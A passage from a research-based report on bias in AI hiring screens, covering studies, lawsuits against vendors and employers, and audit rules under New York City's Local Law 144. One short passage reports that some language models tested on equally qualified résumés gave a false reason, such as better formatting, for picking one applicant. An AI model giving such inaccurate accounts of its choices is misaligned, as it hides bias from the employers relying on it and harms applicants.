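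The model's own recommendations suggest that this mattered. Their ratio was 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, which implies about 0.68 for the others. That difference of 0.03 arose before any recruiter made a choice, and it is most of the 0.04 difference between the recruiters' results. The paper also reports the 0.04 difference as 0.063, which doesn't match its table. The 0.063 is the difference between the results of recruiters who skipped the list and the results of searches that others made after checking it.

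Differences in occupation explain only part of the overall gap. When Kaya and Bogers compared women and men within each of 87 job categories, women had the lower chance of contact in 85% of them. The women-to-men ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, but 2.43 for medical secretaries.

Jobindex doesn't know who got hired, so the study can't show whether these differences persisted. The researchers inferred some people's gender from their first names, though the trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

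### When software chose more women and minority applicants

In some comparisons, software has favoured under-represented applicants more than recruiters did. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) summarises an early example, a 2022 field study by Pisanelli in which automated résumé screening reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared how recruiters and an AI tool scored the same job interviews. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and asked applicants to record answers to five standard questions. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then independently scored 1,019 interviews.

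| Group | Share of those interviewed | Share of recruiters' top 25% | Share of AI's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% |
| Under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The AI's shortlist included more women than the recruiters' shortlist but failed the four-fifths rule for men. These shares give an impact ratio of about 0.64 for men on the AI's shortlist, below the rule's threshold of 0.8, and about 0.85 for women on the recruiters' shortlist, above it.

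The paper also compares the top 10%, where women made up 58% of the AI's choices. That comparison is less useful because so many applicants tied on the recruiters' scores that the recruiters' top 10% and top 25% contained the same people.

Whether the AI's preference was justified depends on whether its scores were more accurate than the recruiters'. Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants whom the AI scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Only the AI's scores predicted seniority. But they explained only about 2% of the variation in who had a new job, and getting one depends partly on other employers' preferences. The researchers didn't measure how well anyone performed at work.

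The recruiters may have done worse because they formed an opinion too early. Their scores for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. An applicant's appearance or voice could also have influenced the recruiters, because they watched or listened to the recording while the AI read only a transcript. Giving recruiters the same transcripts would show how much of the gap this explains.

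The recorded interview put women at a disadvantage. Only 40% of the people invited to one completed it, and women's completion rate was about 5 percentage points lower than men's. In a control group whose members only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued and there was no gender gap. Combining the completion rates with the shortlists gives a woman roughly 0.75 times a man's chance of getting from invitation to shortlist with the recruiters' scores, and 1.4 times with the AI's.

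AI can also conduct the interview and leave the decision to a person. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human or an AI interviewer, and human recruiters evaluated all the interviews. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also half as likely to report gender discrimination, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works. Those reports measure how applicants felt about the interview, and men and women could still have received offers at different rates.

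### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct a racial bias. Their 528 online participants completed 1,526 usable hiring tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants. Two applicants were White and two were from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). These four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded tasks in which the participant chose him.

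Participants therefore had to choose either two White applicants and one from the other group, or the reverse. The table shows how often they chose two White applicants. The "strong" recommendations were for both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately in favour of White applicants | 75% | 70% |
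| Strongly in favour of White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately against White applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Strongly against White applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they saw no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants mostly favored whichever group the AI favored. The 90% is the share of tasks, not places. If two White applicants get through in 90% of tasks and one does in the rest, White applicants get about 63% of the places, and the impact ratio for the other group is 0.58.

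The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a bad recommendation. The four applicants were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a clearly worse one, and they had little time to find a reason to disagree. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring. However, experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis, and real recruiters may also have only a minute for each résumé.

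Wilson and colleagues tested one possible remedy, an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure how strongly participants associated race with status. Participants who took this test before the hiring task chose applicants who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, for example by choosing more Black applicants for high-status jobs. But the effect of taking the test first depended on the type of job, and none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the remedy is promising but unproven.

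Doubting the AI also only partly protected participants from its influence. For high-status jobs, those who considered its recommendations poor were still 45% less likely to favour White applicants when the AI strongly opposed them than when there was no AI. Participants gave these opinions after the task, so the results don't show whether teaching people to be sceptical would help.

Research on recruiters is consistent with this. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites a study in which even experienced recruiters who said they distrusted AI could accept its inconsistent advice. Kaya and Bogers describe another, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which a better AI made experienced recruiters perform worse than inexperienced ones, apparently because they paid less attention.

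### How the presentation of a score affects its use

The same score can look different depending on how the software describes it. "There is a 90% chance of hiring someone worse" sounds better than "There is a 10% chance of hiring someone as good or better", though they mean the same thing. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 750 online participants to decide whether to interview students, with help from AI recommendations. He varied the wording of the recommendations (positive, negative or neutral) and whether the AI seemed like a person, a robot or neither.

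The wording had no significant effect. Participants agreed with the AI less often when it seemed human, the opposite of what the researcher had expected. Each of the nine combinations had only about 83 people, so the study could have missed a small effect of wording.

The other information a recruiter sees may matter more than the wording of the question. *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019) varied the proportion of men and women on a list of candidates. According to Kaya and Bogers' summary, a balanced list reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others people's own preferences were too strong for this to work.

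A more detailed report can also lead recruiters to choose different people. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, had 1,108 applicants for software jobs complete an AI interview. Some recruiters saw each applicant's résumé and a score for how well it matched the job. Others also saw a report rating the skills the applicant had shown in the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen the report.

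When recruiters saw the report, 46% of the applicants they shortlisted passed the final interview, compared with 29% when they didn't see it. Recruiters with the report also chose people whose résumé scores were 5.6 points lower on average, so they were willing to overrule one score when they had better evidence. The experiment had only 140 finalists and mainly tested the quality of the shortlist, not gaps between groups. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interview software.

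### What selection hides

Employers usually learn how well someone works only by hiring them. If a screen wrongly rejects many capable women, its records contain no evidence of how well they would have done.

This also makes it hard to check whether a score is accurate. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance among all applicants. If the employer hires only the top 10% by score, the correlation among those hired falls to about 0.23 because their scores are similar. The employer could wrongly conclude that the score was nearly useless. Avery and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following up people with low scores as well as high ones, but they had no interview scores for people who never completed an interview.

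Those people may differ in ways that a résumé doesn't show. In a second experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to a hiring process with or without an AI interview, and 75% of those invited to the interview didn't complete it. Five months later, in a sample of LinkedIn profiles, 16% of those who had dropped out had a new job, compared with 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed. Completing the interview may therefore be a sign that someone is searching hard for work. The finalists from the process with the interview did better, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better information from that of more motivated applicants.

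Comparing men and women after they are hired can be misleading too. Suppose men and women are equally capable on average, but a screen takes five points off every woman's score. The women who pass have to be better than the men who barely pass, so the women hired will probably perform better on average. An employer who saw only the new hires' performance reviews might think the screen had favoured women.

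## Hiring-tool failures on record

Lawsuits, complaints to government agencies and news reports concern screens that companies built or used, so they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for in an experiment. But companies rarely explain how a screen works unless a court orders them to, and many disputes end before anyone examines the software.

How much a record establishes depends on how far the dispute went. An allegation is one side's account. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has only decided that the allegations, if true, could plausibly support a legal claim. A settlement ends a case without deciding who was right. No court in the cases below has found, after weighing the evidence, that an AI screen discriminated.

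### Amazon's résumé scorer

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had abandoned the project, citing five anonymous people familiar with it. Amazon had trained the models on résumés it received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software treated men and women unequally for technical jobs. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

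The criterion was roughly how much an applicant resembled people in Amazon's past records. Reuters didn't specify which outcome the models were predicting. A model that predicts whom Amazon hired would learn the recruiters' preferences, while one that recognises typical résumés would learn who tended to apply.

Amazon's engineers made the software ignore the gendered terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't pick up other signs of gender. It also often recommended unqualified people, so bias was not the only reason to abandon it.

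It is unclear whether any woman lost a job because of Amazon's software. Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Nobody has published the scores or selection rates. The case is good evidence that a screen can learn signs of gender from past applications, but weak evidence of how the tool affected applicants.

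### iTutorGroup's age limits

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued the company in 2022, alleging that its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The agency said that more than 200 qualified applicants lost their chance this way. One of them applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview.

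She had in effect run a paired-application test on herself. A test that varied only names would have missed the problem, because both applicants in each pair would have been the same age.

In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 per rejected applicant, and denied wrongdoing. The alleged rule didn't need AI, because it only required comparing an applicant's age with a limit, though news reports often described the case as the first settlement over AI in hiring. The settlement doesn't establish who chose the age limits or why they differed for men and women.

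### HireVue's video assessments

HireVue sells software for recorded video interviews. In 2019 *The Washington Post* reported that the software turned applicants' facial movements, words and voices into a score, and that facial movements could make up to 29% of it. Few companies have disclosed the weight of any factor in a commercial screen.

That November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. It alleged that HireVue claimed to measure traits such as cognitive ability and emotional intelligence without showing that its methods were accurate. Much of this dispute was about what candidates were judged on. Facial movements might reveal nothing about who could do the job, even if the software treated every group's faces alike.

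HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. It said language analysis had improved so much that the visual analysis no longer added much to its predictions. The decision was the company's own, and no agency had found the facial analysis biased.

In another case, an applicant sued CVS, alleging that the pharmacy chain broke a Massachusetts law against lie detector tests in hiring by using HireVue interviews to help judge applicants' honesty. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2024, and the parties later settled.

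HireVue continued to score what applicants said. Software must first turn that speech into text, and it tends to make more mistakes with deaf speakers and some accents. Like an error in parsing a résumé, a transcription mistake can affect every later stage.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, a financial software company, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. They allege that Intuit refused to provide human captioning for her HireVue interview, then turned her down and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies deny the allegations, and HireVue says that Intuit didn't use its AI scoring for this interview. If HireVue is right, the complaint concerns the accessibility of the interview rather than bias in AI scoring.

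### The claim against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the case with the widest potential reach. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and manage job applications, and some of its features use AI to assess applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools.

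In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts several of Mobley's examples of being rejected for jobs. While working for Hewlett Packard as a contractor, he applied for a job there with requirements that allegedly matched those of his existing role, and the company rejected him the next month. He applied to Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. His résumé doesn't state his race or age, but it lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

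These facts are suggestive, but each has other possible explanations. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Among so many applicants, this would happen to some people without any bias, and much more often to people whose experience was a poor match.

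A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that software made the decision, but the software could have been applying a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit, rather than an AI score.

### Whether a vendor can be the employers' agent

Workday didn't employ Mobley or turn him down for a job of its own, so he had to show that discrimination law covered Workday. He argued that it was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers that used its software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't support any of these theories, but allowed him to file a new one.

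In July 2024 Lin accepted the agent theory. The federal laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring. Lin rejected the employment agency theory. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley hadn't plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let the claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability go ahead.

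Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be an agent, because the employer alone chose the rule. The law firm Seyfarth quotes her explanation that Workday differs because its tools allegedly "perform a traditional hiring function of rejecting candidates at the screening stage".

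This distinction would be harder to apply to a screen built on a language model. Suppose an employer writes the question "Would this applicant fit our culture?" and a vendor's model answers it. The employer chooses the criterion, as it would with a spreadsheet, but what "fit" means for each applicant depends on the model. Lin's rulings so far don't settle who would be responsible for a disparity.

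### What counts as a denied recommendation

In February 2025 Mobley asked to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over as a *collective action*, which people must choose to join. Lin gave preliminary approval that May (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

Her order gives the clearest public account of what one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, measures. The tool uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and from an applicant's materials, then assesses how well they match. The employer sees one of six results: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". The criterion is therefore skill match, and each employer decides how to use the labels.

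The collective covers people who were "denied employment recommendations" since September 2020. Lin set three conditions for such a denial: Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application; the result was not a recommendation to hire; and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

She didn't decide which labels count as a recommendation. A "low" score could clearly be a denial, but she left open whether any score below "strong" would be one too. That choice would also affect any measurement of disparate impact. The table uses invented figures for 100 applicants aged 40 or over and 100 younger ones. The older group receives fewer "strong" labels and more "low" ones.

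| Labels that go forward | Aged 40 or over | Under 40 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Strong or good | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Strong, good or fair | 80 | 85 | 0.94 |

The same labels would therefore fail the four-fifths rule if an employer interviewed only "strong" applicants, but pass easily if it rejected only "low" ones. This gives some support to Workday's argument that its software's effects depend on its customers. But Lin held that such differences don't prevent a collective action at this stage, because all its members share the question of whether the system has an overall disparate impact.

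Less is known about the other tools. Mobley alleges that the Workday Assessment Connector learns which applicants an employer dislikes and recommends fewer people like them. If so, it learns its criterion from past hiring, much as Amazon's tool did. Workday said at a hearing that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features, but presented no evidence for this.

In July 2025 Lin added people assessed by HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. HiredScore's Spotlight feature compares applicants with a vacancy, and its Fetch feature suggests a company's current employees and past applicants for other jobs. PPC Land reports that Spotlight considers the job title, the description, and the locations of the job and the applicant. Location can be relevant to a job, but people of different races often live in different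 areas, so this neutral criterion could have unequal effects. Nobody has published figures that would show whether it does.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) also points out that much of the court's reasoning refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining the term. This makes it harder to connect the legal claims to a particular question or score.

### How large the case is

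Some reports greatly overstate how many people Workday's AI rejected. For example, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites about 1.1 billion applications rejected using the software. That number comes from Workday and counts rejections at employers using its software, whether or not they had turned on any AI feature. Workday used it to argue that the group would be too large to notify. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join.

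Notifying the right people was difficult because Workday didn't want to reveal its customers. In August 2025, Lin proposed a plan under which applicants would have to type in the names of employers to which they had applied (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025, tentative ruling). Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). More than 15,000 did.

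### The rulings of 2026

Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Heather Bussing called the outcome unsurprising, since courts had allowed such claims for years. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's list of reports on the case.

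The March order also dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with cancer and asthma, because she hadn't explained how the software could detect those conditions. The plaintiffs then revised the claim to allege that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment. The Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as another example.

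On June 22 Lin allowed the revised claim to proceed, a narrower decision than some headlines implied. The dispute was over whether the plaintiffs had permission to add these allegations, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin held that they did, but she didn't decide whether Workday's software detects illness or penalises employment gaps.

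The June ruling also let the plaintiffs sue under California law even if they lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. They allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California, and Lin held that the company could be directly liable for what it does there. She dismissed a new claim about discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. She also struck a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff.

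### Evidence the plaintiffs could not get

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. The results of Workday's own bias tests might help, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep the data private. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday hadn't lost that protection by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

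Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because it had no right to obtain that data on demand. Yet some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She encouraged the two sides to find a solution. She did order Workday to provide documents it had prepared for federal agencies about its own workforce and hiring, because it uses the same AI tools as its customers.

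So Workday can tell the public that it tests for bias without showing the plaintiffs the results. Outsiders can't treat the existence of a test as evidence that the tool passed it. Keeping the results private isn't evidence that they are bad either, because companies often keep legal advice confidential and might stop testing if opponents could always demand the data.

### Workday's defence

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which could include people who never signed up. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the existing age collective. If she does, the 15,000 people who joined it would have to pursue their claims individually.

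Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to turn on and how to set them up. Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, so in Workday's view there is no single system to judge.

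Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever assessed most of the people who joined the lawsuit. In written statements, applicants reported rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not.

This is a strong objection to using the applicants' experiences as proof, but much weaker evidence that the software is fair. Suppose the AI features reduced an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%, while younger applicants stayed at 10%. After 100 applications, the older person would have about 92 rejections instead of 90, too small a difference to notice from experience. Yet the impact ratio would be 0.80. To detect the difference, someone would have to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features.

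According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested that graduation dates or work experience could indicate who was over 40. Those clues might be good enough to identify people to notify, but graduation dates would misclassify some people who studied later in life, making a small disparity harder to measure.

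More generally, Workday says its technology assesses only qualifications, not race, age or disability. Even if true, this defence mainly answers a claim of disparate treatment, because screening for skills that recent graduates are more likely to list could still disadvantage older applicants.

Lin plans to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The legal theory that a vendor can be an agent has survived for more than two years, but nobody has publicly shown how often Workday's features recommend older and younger applicants.

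### Eightfold's hidden scores

In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, which makes Match Score, in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold collected information about applicants from outside sources and rated their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Employers, they say, could then discard applicants with low scores before anyone read their applications. Eightfold denies wrongdoing and says it uses information that applicants choose to share or its customers provide.

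The plaintiffs in the lawsuit argue that the scores are consumer reports, like those used to check someone's credit, and that applicants therefore have a right to see them and correct mistakes. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, and their case doesn't depend on showing discrimination.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find out whether a score was based on a wrong date or a job they never had. That wouldn't necessarily reveal a gap between groups, because each report contains only one person's score. "Likelihood of success" is also ambiguous, because someone who sees only a number can't tell whether it predicts good work or, as in the study by Eightfold's own researchers, an employer's approval.

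### An employer as the defendant

A newer discrimination case is against an employer instead of a vendor. In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker, sued the radio company Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan. He alleges that the company rejected him for about 150 jobs using a screening tool, made by the vendor iCIMS, that relied on details such as education, past employers and postcode that can indicate race.

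As in Mobley's case, the number of rejections doesn't prove that the tool caused them. But an employer should have records that a vendor may lack, including who else applied, whom its recruiters interviewed and whether they followed the scores.

### Questions, combination rules and neither

Amazon's scorer and HireVue's facial analysis relate most directly to the choice of criterion. Amazon's problem came from treating past applications as a model for future ones. The HireVue dispute was over whether a face contains useful information about the traits employers wanted to measure. The allegations against Workday about signs of illness and the Assessment Connector would also concern the criterion, if the plaintiffs can prove them.

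The *Mobley* case could also provide important evidence about cut-offs and combination rules, because employers can use the same skill-match label in different ways. So far, the public record doesn't show how any employer used it. HireVue's 29% is a maximum weight for one part of a score, which isn't enough to calculate how the whole score affected anyone.

iTutorGroup's alleged age limits bear on neither choice in any interesting way, because such a rule is discriminatory in itself. The Eightfold lawsuit is about access to scores, and the complaint against HireVue and Intuit may turn out to be only about captions.

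None of these records includes the wording of any question an employer asked a language model, so the cases can't yet be compared with the experiments on paraphrases, forced choices and reversed questions. A company's screen could have any of the problems found in those experiments, and an applicant couldn't tell from a rejection email.

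## How audits test a screen, and what the law asks them to measure

Auditors can sometimes see a screen's question, weights and cut-off, which are hidden from applicants. When auditors can't see them, they may still be able to run the screen many times and compare the results. Auditors have four main methods, and each finds problems that the others miss.

Suppose a screen has three faults. It takes two points off résumés with women's names, it rejects anyone who has spent a year out of work, and it often overlooks a required qualification. An auditor who compares men's and women's selection rates may find a gap, but not its cause. A paired-application test will reveal the penalty for names but not the rule about time out of work. The screen's settings will show that rule but not the penalty, which nobody wrote down. The third fault may affect men and women equally, so the auditor will find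 it only by using test cases in which one applicant is known to be better.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics | Results for real applicants, with their race and sex | A gap in selection rates | The cause of the gap |
| Paired applications | A way to run the screen | A response to names or other signals | Neutral criteria that exclude more of one group |
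| Inspection of criteria and weights | The prompt, rules, weights and cut-off | Requirements that the job doesn't need | How the model applies them |
| Test cases with a known better candidate | A way to run the screen, and a job description | Failure to recognise qualifications | Whether those qualifications matter at work |

An employer can use any of these methods except outcome statistics before the screen has judged a single real applicant.

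### Test cases with a known better candidate

A model's accuracy is hard to check because usually nobody knows which applicant is better. Recruiters' choices are a poor standard, since recruiters make mistakes and have their own biases. Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by building pairs of applicants in which one has everything the other has and something more.

They started with a real job advertisement. A language model sorted its contents into required and preferred qualifications, then wrote a base résumé with all the required ones and none of the preferred ones. To create a weaker applicant, the model removed one, two or three required qualifications at random. To create a stronger one, it added one, two or three preferred qualifications. For equal pairs, the researchers used reworded copies with different signals of race and gender, as in their tests of names. They then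 calculated two measures:

criterion validity = share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better applicant

discriminant validity = share of equal pairs in which the model declines to pick either

"Criterion validity" here means the model follows the advertisement. Personnel psychologists use the term for how well a score predicts an outcome such as job performance, which a test with invented applicants can't measure.

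Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the nine models, with an average criterion validity of 0.96. The table shows how much harder the task was when the applicants differed in only one qualification. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Better applicant picked, one difference | Better applicant picked, three differences | Declined to pick between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
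| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |

When one applicant in a pair was stronger, most errors were failures to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 made an error in about 4% of these pairs but picked the weaker applicant in only about 0.3%. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the nine models that mostly erred by picking the weaker applicant, which accounted for 65% of its errors.

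The two measures need to be read together, because a model that never chose anyone would have a discriminant validity of 1 and a criterion validity of 0. Llama 3.3 70B shows this pattern in part. It scored very well on equal pairs but made no choice in about half of the pairs with one real difference.

When the résumés signalled race and gender, most models chose neither applicant in less than 90% of equally qualified pairs. They generally did worse when the signal was an award from a professional association than when it was a name. Some explanations described the applicants as equally qualified but gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting. With explicit signals, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When Castleman and colleagues did not allow ties, the models picked White men least often, although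 GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The figure of 0.96 is probably too high for a real screen. Criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average when the researchers used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. Real applicants also seldom differ so neatly. If one has more experience and the other has a better degree, this method can't determine which of them the screen should choose.

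### What New York City requires

The best-known law on auditing hiring software is New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that screens applicants in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

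The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares *scoring rates*:

scoring rate = share of a group's applicants who score above the median of all applicants

impact ratio for scoring = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

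The law sets no minimum for either kind of ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.58 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though laws against discrimination would still apply.

The city's rules illustrate scoring with an invented tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". 37.5% of White applicants and 64.2% of Hispanic applicants score above the median, a ratio of 0.58. The auditor doesn't have to ask whether culture fit matters for the job, or how the tool judges it. Some of the groups are also tiny. Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 0.33, and three more would have doubled it to 0.67.

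Many screens may fall outside the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If recruiters give a model's score and their own reading of the résumé equal weight, their employer could reasonably decide that the law doesn't apply.

This makes it hard to tell how many employers are breaking the law. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), covers every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to their summary, an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 reports. Its title refers to the problem that an employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law or may have decided that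 its tool isn't covered.

### Passing at the median and failing at the cut-off

An employer with many applicants will rarely interview the whole top half. In the earlier pool with a standardised gap of 0.2, the impact ratio was 0.85 when half of the applicants went forward and 0.70 when only a tenth did. An audit that uses the median score as its cutoff would give 0.85 in both cases. The tool would therefore pass the four-fifths rule in its audit even if the employer interviews only the top 10%, where the ratio is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

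The audit can also make a screen look worse than it is. With a gap of 0.3, the ratio at the median is 0.79, but an employer who uses the same scores to reject only the bottom 10% has a ratio of 0.94.

Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. The rules set only a minimum, so an auditor may also measure disparities at the employer's real cut-off.

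Local Law 144 lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can also hide a disparity. Suppose a strict employer passes 100 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.60. A lenient employer passes 800 of 1,000 in each group. Together they pass 900 of 2,000 men and 860 of 2,000 women, a ratio of 0.96, and both employers can publish that figure. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's published audit came from that employer.

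They also found that several audits of HireVue tools, posted by different companies, seemed to include identical results. Shared data could be a legitimate explanation, but the reports didn't make the reason clear.

### Applicants missing from the count

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some of this information was missing. They calculated how far the missing applicants could change each result. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants passed, and *x* other applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

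*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the missing applicants were group members who failed, and the upper limit assumes that they were all group members who passed.

We can apply this to an example in the city's rules. A tool selects 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men, which gives women a ratio of 0.98. Another 250 applicants have an unknown sex or race. If all of them were women, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, depending on how many the tool selected. For Native American applicants, of whom there are only 41, the reported ratio is 0.85 but the range runs from 0.12 to 1.78.

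These are extreme cases, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Across the real audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption, compared with 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants passed, which the law doesn't require.

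Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. *Null Compliance* had found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. This is consistent with the later result because each audit can contain many ratios, so a small share of low ones can affect many audits.

If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. About 16% of the audit reports did this. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, in another every group had the same selection rate, and neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real people.

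### How the city enforced the law

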